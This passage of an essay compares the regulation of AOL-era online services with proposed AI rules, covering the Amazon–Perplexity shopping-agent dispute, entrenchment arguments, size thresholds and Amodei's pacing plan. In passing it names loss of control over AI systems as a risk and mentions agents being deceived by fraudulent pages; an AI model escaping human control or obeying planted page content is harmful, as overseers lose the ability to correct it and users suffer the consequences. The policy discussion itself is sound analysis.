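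On 18 August, Amazon asked a larger panel of the court to rehear the case (Yona, 2026). It argued that the ruling weakened website owners' power to set terms for "potentially destructive AI agents", according to MediaPost's *Amazon Presses Perplexity Shopping Agent Ban*. A software industry association supported Amazon, saying that the ruling left unclear when a company is responsible for what its agent does. That question matters beyond competition because shoppers will want to know who must pay if their agent buys the wrong thing or is deceived by a fraudulent page. The Knight First Amendment Institute, a free-speech organisation, had joined the ACLU in arguing against Amazon's reading of the law.

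The court refused a rehearing on 10 September, and the case is going back to the district court, according to Everything-PR (2026), a public-relations trade site. The August ruling does not require Amazon to let in outside agents. Amazon can still try to detect and block them, much as AOL blocked Microsoft's messaging program in 1999.

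## Does the AOL story tell us anything about rules for AI?

Opponents of early AI rules point out that Congress left most of the internet alone in the 1990s and that AOL lost its lead anyway. Supporters of access rules answer that ISPs reached AOL's customers over telephone lines that regulators had forced open. Both accounts are accurate, so both sides of the AI debate cite the 1990s. How much weight the AOL story deserves depends on how closely AI companies resemble the closed online services.

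### Who cites the early internet, and why

The analyst Ben Thompson applied the entrenchment argument to AI in Stratechery's *Attenuating Innovation (AI)*, published the week in 2023 that President Biden signed an executive order on AI. Earlier that year, many AI researchers and executives had signed a letter ranking the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Thompson counted 30 signatories from OpenAI, 15 from Anthropic and 81 from Google, but only two low-level employees from Meta and none from Apple or Amazon. He wrote that if regulation protects established firms, it is notable that the early winners "seem the most invested in generating alarm".

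The count of signatures is weaker evidence than it looks, because a theory in which both leaders and laggards gain from alarm can fit almost any list. Google had the most signatories although Thompson thought it was slow to release products, and he explained this by saying that caution suited Google too.

Thompson, who did not mention AOL, pointed to 1991, when General Electric was the most valuable American company and IBM was the only technology firm in the top ten. He suspected that light regulation had something to do with the change since then, but did not call it the cause.

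Stephen Moore, a conservative economist, wrote in The Washington Times (2025) that Congress and the Clinton administration kept internet start-ups free of regulation, taxes and lawsuits, and that AOL, Netscape and Myspace then gave way to better rivals. He wants the same freedom for AI. But AOL lost its subscribers mostly to broadband from cable and telephone companies, two heavily regulated industries. Microsoft and Apple, which Moore lists among the superior newcomers, are older than AOL. And Microsoft beat Netscape partly by methods that federal courts found illegal.

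Dickinson adopts what Adam Thierer calls "permissionless innovation", preferring law that responds to harm after it happens. Dickinson's most useful example is California's 2018 privacy law. A property developer threatened to put a strict privacy measure to the voters, so legislators hurried through a bill that relied partly on wording from lobbyists. In its own assessment, the state then expected small firms to bear a disproportionate share of the cost. Dickinson doesn't accuse anyone of bad faith, since legislators needed technical advice and the people who could give it worked for the companies.

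He also cites a March 2025 letter to the White House in which OpenAI recommended banning models from its Chinese competitor DeepSeek. That is a clearer attempt to exclude a rival than most safety proposals suspected of the same aim.

Tom Wheeler, the former FCC chairman, draws the opposite lesson. He argues that Google and Facebook relied on openness to grow and then denied it to others, and that AI companies can do the same with data, computing power and models. Brookings' *Governing the AI transition* (2026) sets out his remedy, which would first require owners of computing power and models to offer them to everyone, including competitors, on fair and non-discriminatory terms. Safety testing, audits and antitrust cases would follow. Wheeler thinks these are impossible without the access requirement because nobody can audit a system they cannot see, but Britain's AI Security Institute has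 tested models before release without any requirement that their developers sell to rivals. He also concedes that after the Telecommunications Act of 1996, the law he takes as his model, "scale won" and the telephone and cable industries consolidated again.

Steve Case, who ran AOL, stands somewhere between Wheeler and Thierer. In *What the AI Generation Can Learn from the Dotcom Bust*, he asks for "surgical" regulation and warns that premature rules can stifle progress. But he credits government with two decisions that made the internet possible, the breakup of AT&T and the opening of the network to everyone. He worries that a few dominant firms now control the main AI models, and hopes open-source AI will keep the field open. He oversimplifies part of the contrast between the two eras when he recalls that large corporations mostly stayed on the sidelines in the 1990s, which left room for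 AOL. AOL's three main rivals in 1993 belonged to IBM and Sears (jointly), H&R Block, and General Electric.

*Is OpenAI Today's Netscape?* (Battelle, 2025) addresses regulation only indirectly. John Battelle, a journalist who helped launch *Wired*, was answering the investor Fred Wilson, who had compared the race between OpenAI and Google to the browser war between Netscape and Microsoft. Wilson noted that the browser war turned out to be a sideshow because the search engine was the most important program. Battelle suggested that the comparison might be off by a decade, and that ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini could be the equivalents of CompuServe, AOL and MSN, with the open network still to come.

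Others draw the opposite lesson from social media, saying that Congress regulated it too late and should not repeat the mistake with AI. *Will AI Regulation "Avoid Past Mistakes" or Just Make Different Ones?*, from the technology think tank ITIF, argues that nobody agrees on what better social media would have looked like, let alone which early rule would have produced it. The objection is sound, and it applies equally to anyone who is sure that early rules would have kept AOL dominant.

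### A version with the dates wrong

Contrary Research's *From Open Internet to Closed AI* (2023), by the venture investor Kyle Harrison, calls the two periods a "near-perfect parallel". It says that in the 1990s AT&T and Verizon lobbied to become the internet's toll booths, Disney and Time Warner lobbied for stricter copyright, and AOL lobbied for rules that favored its walled garden. Harrison writes that most of them failed because of net neutrality and huge online protests.

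Verizon did not exist under that name until 2000. The FCC adopted its first binding net neutrality rules in 2010, and protests stopped two copyright bills in January 2012. In the 1990s the copyright lobby mostly won. In 1998 Congress lengthened copyright by 20 years and banned tools for breaking copy protection.

Harrison gives no source for the claim about AOL, and AOL's record mostly contradicts it. The company sued to stop the Communications Decency Act, fought per-minute charges on ISPs and campaigned to open cable lines. It came closest to fitting Harrison's claim after it agreed to buy Time Warner, when it dropped the cable campaign and resisted the FCC's condition on messaging. Even then, AOL was trying to avoid rules on itself, not to impose them on outsiders. An established firm can also protect its position by avoiding rules, so AOL's history is weak evidence against regulation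 in general.

His claim that users forced AOL to open its closed service is better supported. His worry about AI is also reasonable, because large companies can absorb new legal duties more easily than start-ups can.

### Where the comparison fits

An AI assistant is a walled garden in much the way AOL was. Its owner chooses the model that answers, the requests it refuses and the outside services it can reach. Developers who build on a closed model pay by the token to use the owner's interface, and the owner can change the price or the terms. Publishers on AOL were in a similar position, though AOL often paid them to join.

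Companies in both industries also grew without knowing what people would use their products for. AOL's predecessor sold games over the telephone, and AOL's members turned out to want chat. Thompson recounts that when an interviewer asked Steve Jobs in 2007 what a phone would do in five years, Jobs said he didn't know, because five years earlier he wouldn't have expected a phone to have maps.

Rules written around an expected use can become outdated quickly for the same reason. *Radical Optionality* (Winter and Bullock, 2026) gives an example from the same period. The Audio Home Recording Act of 1992 regulated home taping, and the personal computer made most of it obsolete almost at once. Winter and Bullock think the hands-off approach to the internet looks better in hindsight. That is true for online services, but their comparison leaves out the rules for the telephone network those services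 ran on.

One of the similarities Battelle saw between AOL and AI chatbots has already weakened. He wrote in December 2025 that chatbots could not act on a user's behalf because commercial websites blocked AI agents. Agents now do a good deal of this work, and Amazon and Perplexity are in a dispute over whether a site can keep them out.

### Where it breaks down

The largest difference is the cost of entry. In 1996 an organisation could put a website online with a computer that cost less than $1,500. Case raised $1 million in AOL's first funding round in 1985 and says some AI start-ups now raise $1 billion. Winter and Bullock report that DeepSeek apparently spent under $6 million on the final training run of the base model behind its R1 system, a figure that excludes experiments, staff and chips. That is cheap for the field, but it would have bought about 4,000 of the 1996 web servers.

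How much a rule matters to a newcomer depends partly on the cost of entering the market. The table compares the set-up fee that the ACLU's hosting company quoted for age checks with a hypothetical AI safety rule that costs every developer $1 million. The $50,000 project is also hypothetical and represents a small firm adapting an open-weight model.

| Project | Cost of building it | Cost of the rule | Rule as a share of building cost |
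|---|---|---|---|
| Website, 1996 | $1,500 | $10,000 | 667% |
| Adapted open-weight model | $50,000 | $1 million | 2,000% |
| Model with a $6 million training run | $6 million | $1 million | 17% |
| Model with a $100 million training run | $100 million | $1 million | 1% |

A developer that can raise $100 million will not give up over the extra 1%. For companies at the frontier, the price of chips is a far bigger barrier than any likely safety rule. The 1990s worry about small publishers applies instead to firms like the one in the second row, which are much more common.

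AOL also faced an existing alternative in the web, which in 1993 was free, public and owned by nobody. No comparable public system is ready to replace ChatGPT. Open-weight models come closest, and they do let customers leave a closed provider, but the companies that make them can stop at any time. The web grew because each new website gave everyone online another place to visit, whereas a firm that runs an open-weight model on its own machines adds nothing for other users. Battelle points out that Google built its search engine on links people had published freely, and he sees no such public resource today because most valuable data is behind logins and terms of service.

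ChatGPT also grew much faster than AOL. AOL took nine years to reach a million subscribers, while Case says ChatGPT reached its first 100 million users in three months. Officials who wanted to watch the online services before deciding anything had most of a decade to do so.

Finally, the harms differ in kind. The Communications Decency Act was about children seeing indecent pictures. A court could suspend it, families could install blocking software, and if the judges had been wrong, Congress could have tried again the next year. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) lists risks that include cyberattacks, biological weapons and loss of control over AI systems. People disagree about how likely these are, but waiting for harm before responding works only if society can recover from the first instance. Society could plainly recover from indecent websites, but it may not be able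 to recover from an engineered disease.

### Amodei's plan and the charge of capture

Dario Amodei is the chief executive of Anthropic, the company that makes Claude. In September 2026 he called for slower AI development, and in November he outlined a law to bring it about. The outline has five parts:

- risk assessments by the developers
- outside testing and auditing
- independent evaluators who work inside the companies with the access an employee would have
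- a speed limit on AI that builds its own successors
- control over the general pace of progress

Under the plan, a developer might have to wait 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one, and government could block risky training. Amodei rejects a general pause as neither feasible nor desirable. According to Parekh (2026), in *AI*, Anthropic already imposes such a wait on itself, for 14 days.

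David Sacks, who advises President Trump on AI, had answered the September essay by telling the leading companies to go ahead and slow down, and to "stop pretending" that they needed anyone's permission (Saunders 2026, *AIPolitics 29*). "I think this is becoming a panic," he told an interviewer (CBS News, *It's up to AI developers to ensure their tech is safe*). After the November essay, he called the plan "regulatory capture" (Axios, *AI leaders beg*, December 2026).

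In his first essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) remarks that Anthropic's support for regulation has already brought accusations of hype, "doomerism" and regulatory capture.

Some people who want AI regulation share part of the suspicion. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, agrees that a commercial race makes AI more dangerous, but points out that Anthropic is winning it and was preparing to go public. Noah (2026), in *There’s a Right Way to Regulate AI—and a Very Wrong Way*, calls Trump a fool for saying no rules are needed, but would not leave the rules to Anthropic and OpenAI.

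We can't settle the question by looking at motives. Amodei writes that Anthropic can raise standards across the industry more easily when it is ahead. If he believes that, he has both a safety reason and a business reason for wanting the lead, and outsiders can't tell which one motivates him. A company's attitude to a rule is also an unreliable sign of whom the rule favours. AOL fought the Communications Decency Act even though it could have complied more easily than most websites.

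The parts of the plan would affect newcomers differently. Risk assessments and audits are fixed costs, but a size threshold can spare small firms from them. Government power to block training deserves the most suspicion because it is closer to the prior approval that protected AT&T.

The effect of the speed limit depends on which developers it applies to. In August 2026, the best open-weight model was about six months behind the best closed ones. If only the leader had to wait, a 60-day delay would let a rival close a third of that gap, and a 90-day delay half of it. A company seeking regulatory capture would have little reason to request such a rule. But if every developer had to wait on reaching the same level of ability, a newcomer would face the same delay later, and the leader would keep its lead.

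Sacks has a fair point that any company can slow down alone. But its customers would then move to a company that hadn't, which is why the leading developers want a rule for all of them. They have also asked for an antitrust exemption, because antitrust law normally forbids competitors from agreeing to hold back better products. The exemption might be justified here, though it would still permit something a cartel would like.

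The plan's prospects are uncertain. *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI* (Terry, 2026) describes a cold reception outside Anthropic. Parekh notes that Democrats take control of both houses of Congress in January 2027. *The New Congress Has a Unique Opportunity for a Sensible Approach* (Londono, 2026) predicts that members will want heavy regulation, but any bill would have to survive a veto from an administration that prefers light regulation.

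### How size thresholds change the argument

The laws of the 1990s mostly treated a hobbyist and AOL alike, but recent AI laws usually apply their main duties only to developers above a certain size. They measure size by money or by the amount of computation used to train a model, counted in floating-point operations (FLOPs).

| Law or bill | Threshold | Status |
|---|---|---|
| California SB 1047 | Models that cost over $100 million to train | Vetoed in 2024 |
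| EU AI Act | Presumes "systemic risk" above 10²⁵ FLOPs | In force |
| California SB 53 | Above 10²⁶ FLOPs, with the fullest duties for companies with over $500 million in yearly revenue | In force |
| Draft federal bill, October 2026 | Above 10²⁵ FLOPs | Circulating in Congress |

A threshold like this greatly weakens the argument that compliance costs protect the leader, because the leading companies pay the full cost and the small developer in the earlier table pays nothing. Similarly, the FCC's condition on AOL left Yahoo and any start-up free to offer video messaging. Thompson complained in 2023 that companies could exceed the size limits in Biden's order only if they were "registered and approved", which would favor large firms. The order required companies to report to the government, but not to get its approval. Winter and Bullock estimate that the rule proposed under the order would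 have required about five companies to each send the government one e-mail every few months. The government abandoned the rule after Trump revoked the order.

Thresholds go out of date, however, and in two directions. Suppose a rented chip performs 1.4 × 10¹⁸ useful operations an hour and costs $2 an hour. Then 10²⁵ operations cost:

10²⁵ ÷ (1.4 × 10¹⁸) × $2 ≈ $14 million

If the rent halves, the cost falls to $7 million, and more start-ups cross the threshold without getting any closer to the frontier. Sacks makes this complaint about the October draft, which he says Anthropic wrote. *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns* (24/7 Wall St., 2026) reports that he thought some of the draft's ideas could be reasonable for true frontier companies but expected it to eventually cover most of Silicon Valley.

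Meanwhile, developers learn to get more from each operation, so dangerous abilities can appear below the threshold. Winter and Bullock's example is SB 1047, whose $100 million cut-off made sense in the summer of 2024 but looked obsolete by January 2025, when DeepSeek released R1. Anthropic's *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (December 2026) reports that most of the Claude models the company released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, took under 10²⁶ operations to train.

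A fixed number can therefore both catch harmless firms and miss powerful models. Winter and Bullock would let an agency define "frontier model" and update the definition, which is much quicker than passing a new law. California considered this in early versions of SB 1047, which left the definition to a regulator. Lawmakers probably added the $100 million figure to reassure start-ups. But an agency that can raise the threshold can also lower it, and the largest companies will have the most lobbyists. A revenue test like the one in SB 53 is easy to check and goes out of date more slowly, but it would miss a small company with a dangerous model.

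Thresholds also fail to protect small firms from cautious customers, as small website vendors found under Europe's data protection law. A hospital choosing an AI supplier may be just as cautious, and an exemption could even hurt a supplier if the hospital prefers companies that regulators inspect.

### Entrenchment as a cost to weigh

Showing that a rule would help the leading firm doesn't show that the rule is a mistake. Drug approval favours large companies, and few people would abolish it for that reason alone. A precautionary rule is worth having if:

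expected harm prevented > cost of complying + cost of entrenchment

Suppose a rule would make customers overpay by $20 billion a year for five years, or $100 billion in all, and that compliance costs little. The rule would break even by cutting the chance of a $5 trillion disaster by two percentage points. Whether to accept the entrenchment therefore depends on whether one expects the rule to cut the chance by more than that. The Communications Decency Act would have prevented little harm, because it could not reach foreign sites and parents had other tools, so its burden on free publishers was enough to condemn it.

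Some scholars argue that even a tiny chance of human extinction outweighs any finite benefit. Winter and Bullock reply that the benefits of AI could be unlimited too, since it might prevent a pandemic or a nuclear war. They also doubt that restraint in democracies would reduce the danger if authoritarian states continued their research.

In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), the Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor challenge the left-hand side of the inequality in another way. They argue that limiting who may build powerful AI, whether through licences, export controls or bans on open-weight models, makes the world less safe. In their view, the knowledge is already too widespread for such limits to last long. While they last, a few companies supply everyone, and a flaw in one model becomes a flaw in every product built on it. Narayanan and Kapoor prefer resilience,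 meaning defences spread widely enough that no single failure does too much damage. If they are right, entrenchment belongs on both sides of the inequality, because it also reduces the harm prevented.

Whether concentration is worse depends on the kind of harm. It is clearly worse when a flaw lets criminals shut down an AI model. Ten hospitals that all used that model would close at once. If each used a different model, one would close and the other nine could take its patients.

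If each company with a model able to help design a biological weapon had a 1% chance a year of losing control of it, the chance of at least one loss a year would be about 2% with two such companies and almost 10% with ten. With this kind of risk, the danger comes from the most careless supplier, and having fewer suppliers reduces it. An open-weight release is the extreme case, since nobody can take back a model once people have downloaded it. The closed services never posed this problem, because nothing a small ISP did could have harmed people on that scale.

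Winter and Bullock propose a way to act before anyone knows which case applies. They say governments should avoid heavy rules for now and spend almost without limit on the ability to write good ones later. They want companies to report test results and safety measures, independent auditors to check them, the law to protect employees who raise alarms, and public agencies to test models themselves. They also favour rules that take effect only when a stated trigger occurs. Hiring experts and setting up secure testing takes years, so a government that waits until the danger is obvious will be too late.

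An agency with its own testers would also answer part of Dickinson's complaint. Legislators in California relied on the industry's expertise because they had none of their own, and such an agency would depend less on what companies chose to tell it. But an agency built to watch an industry can grow into one that licenses it, and Winter and Bullock admit that regulatory regimes are hard to change once they exist.

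The history of online services supports Winter and Bullock's argument better than the hands-off policy they cite does. The FCC began its first Computer Inquiry thirteen years before CompuServe started selling evening computer time to hobbyists. It ended the inquiry by restricting only the telephone companies, which had the power to shut others out, and this is close to what Winter and Bullock recommend.

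The inquiry also took five years to reach its first decision. In his essay *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei argues that keeping options open is no longer enough, because political institutions move too slowly for the technology. He writes that AI models could hardly produce one sensible line of code four years earlier, but by June 2026 were doing most of the programming at the leading AI developers.
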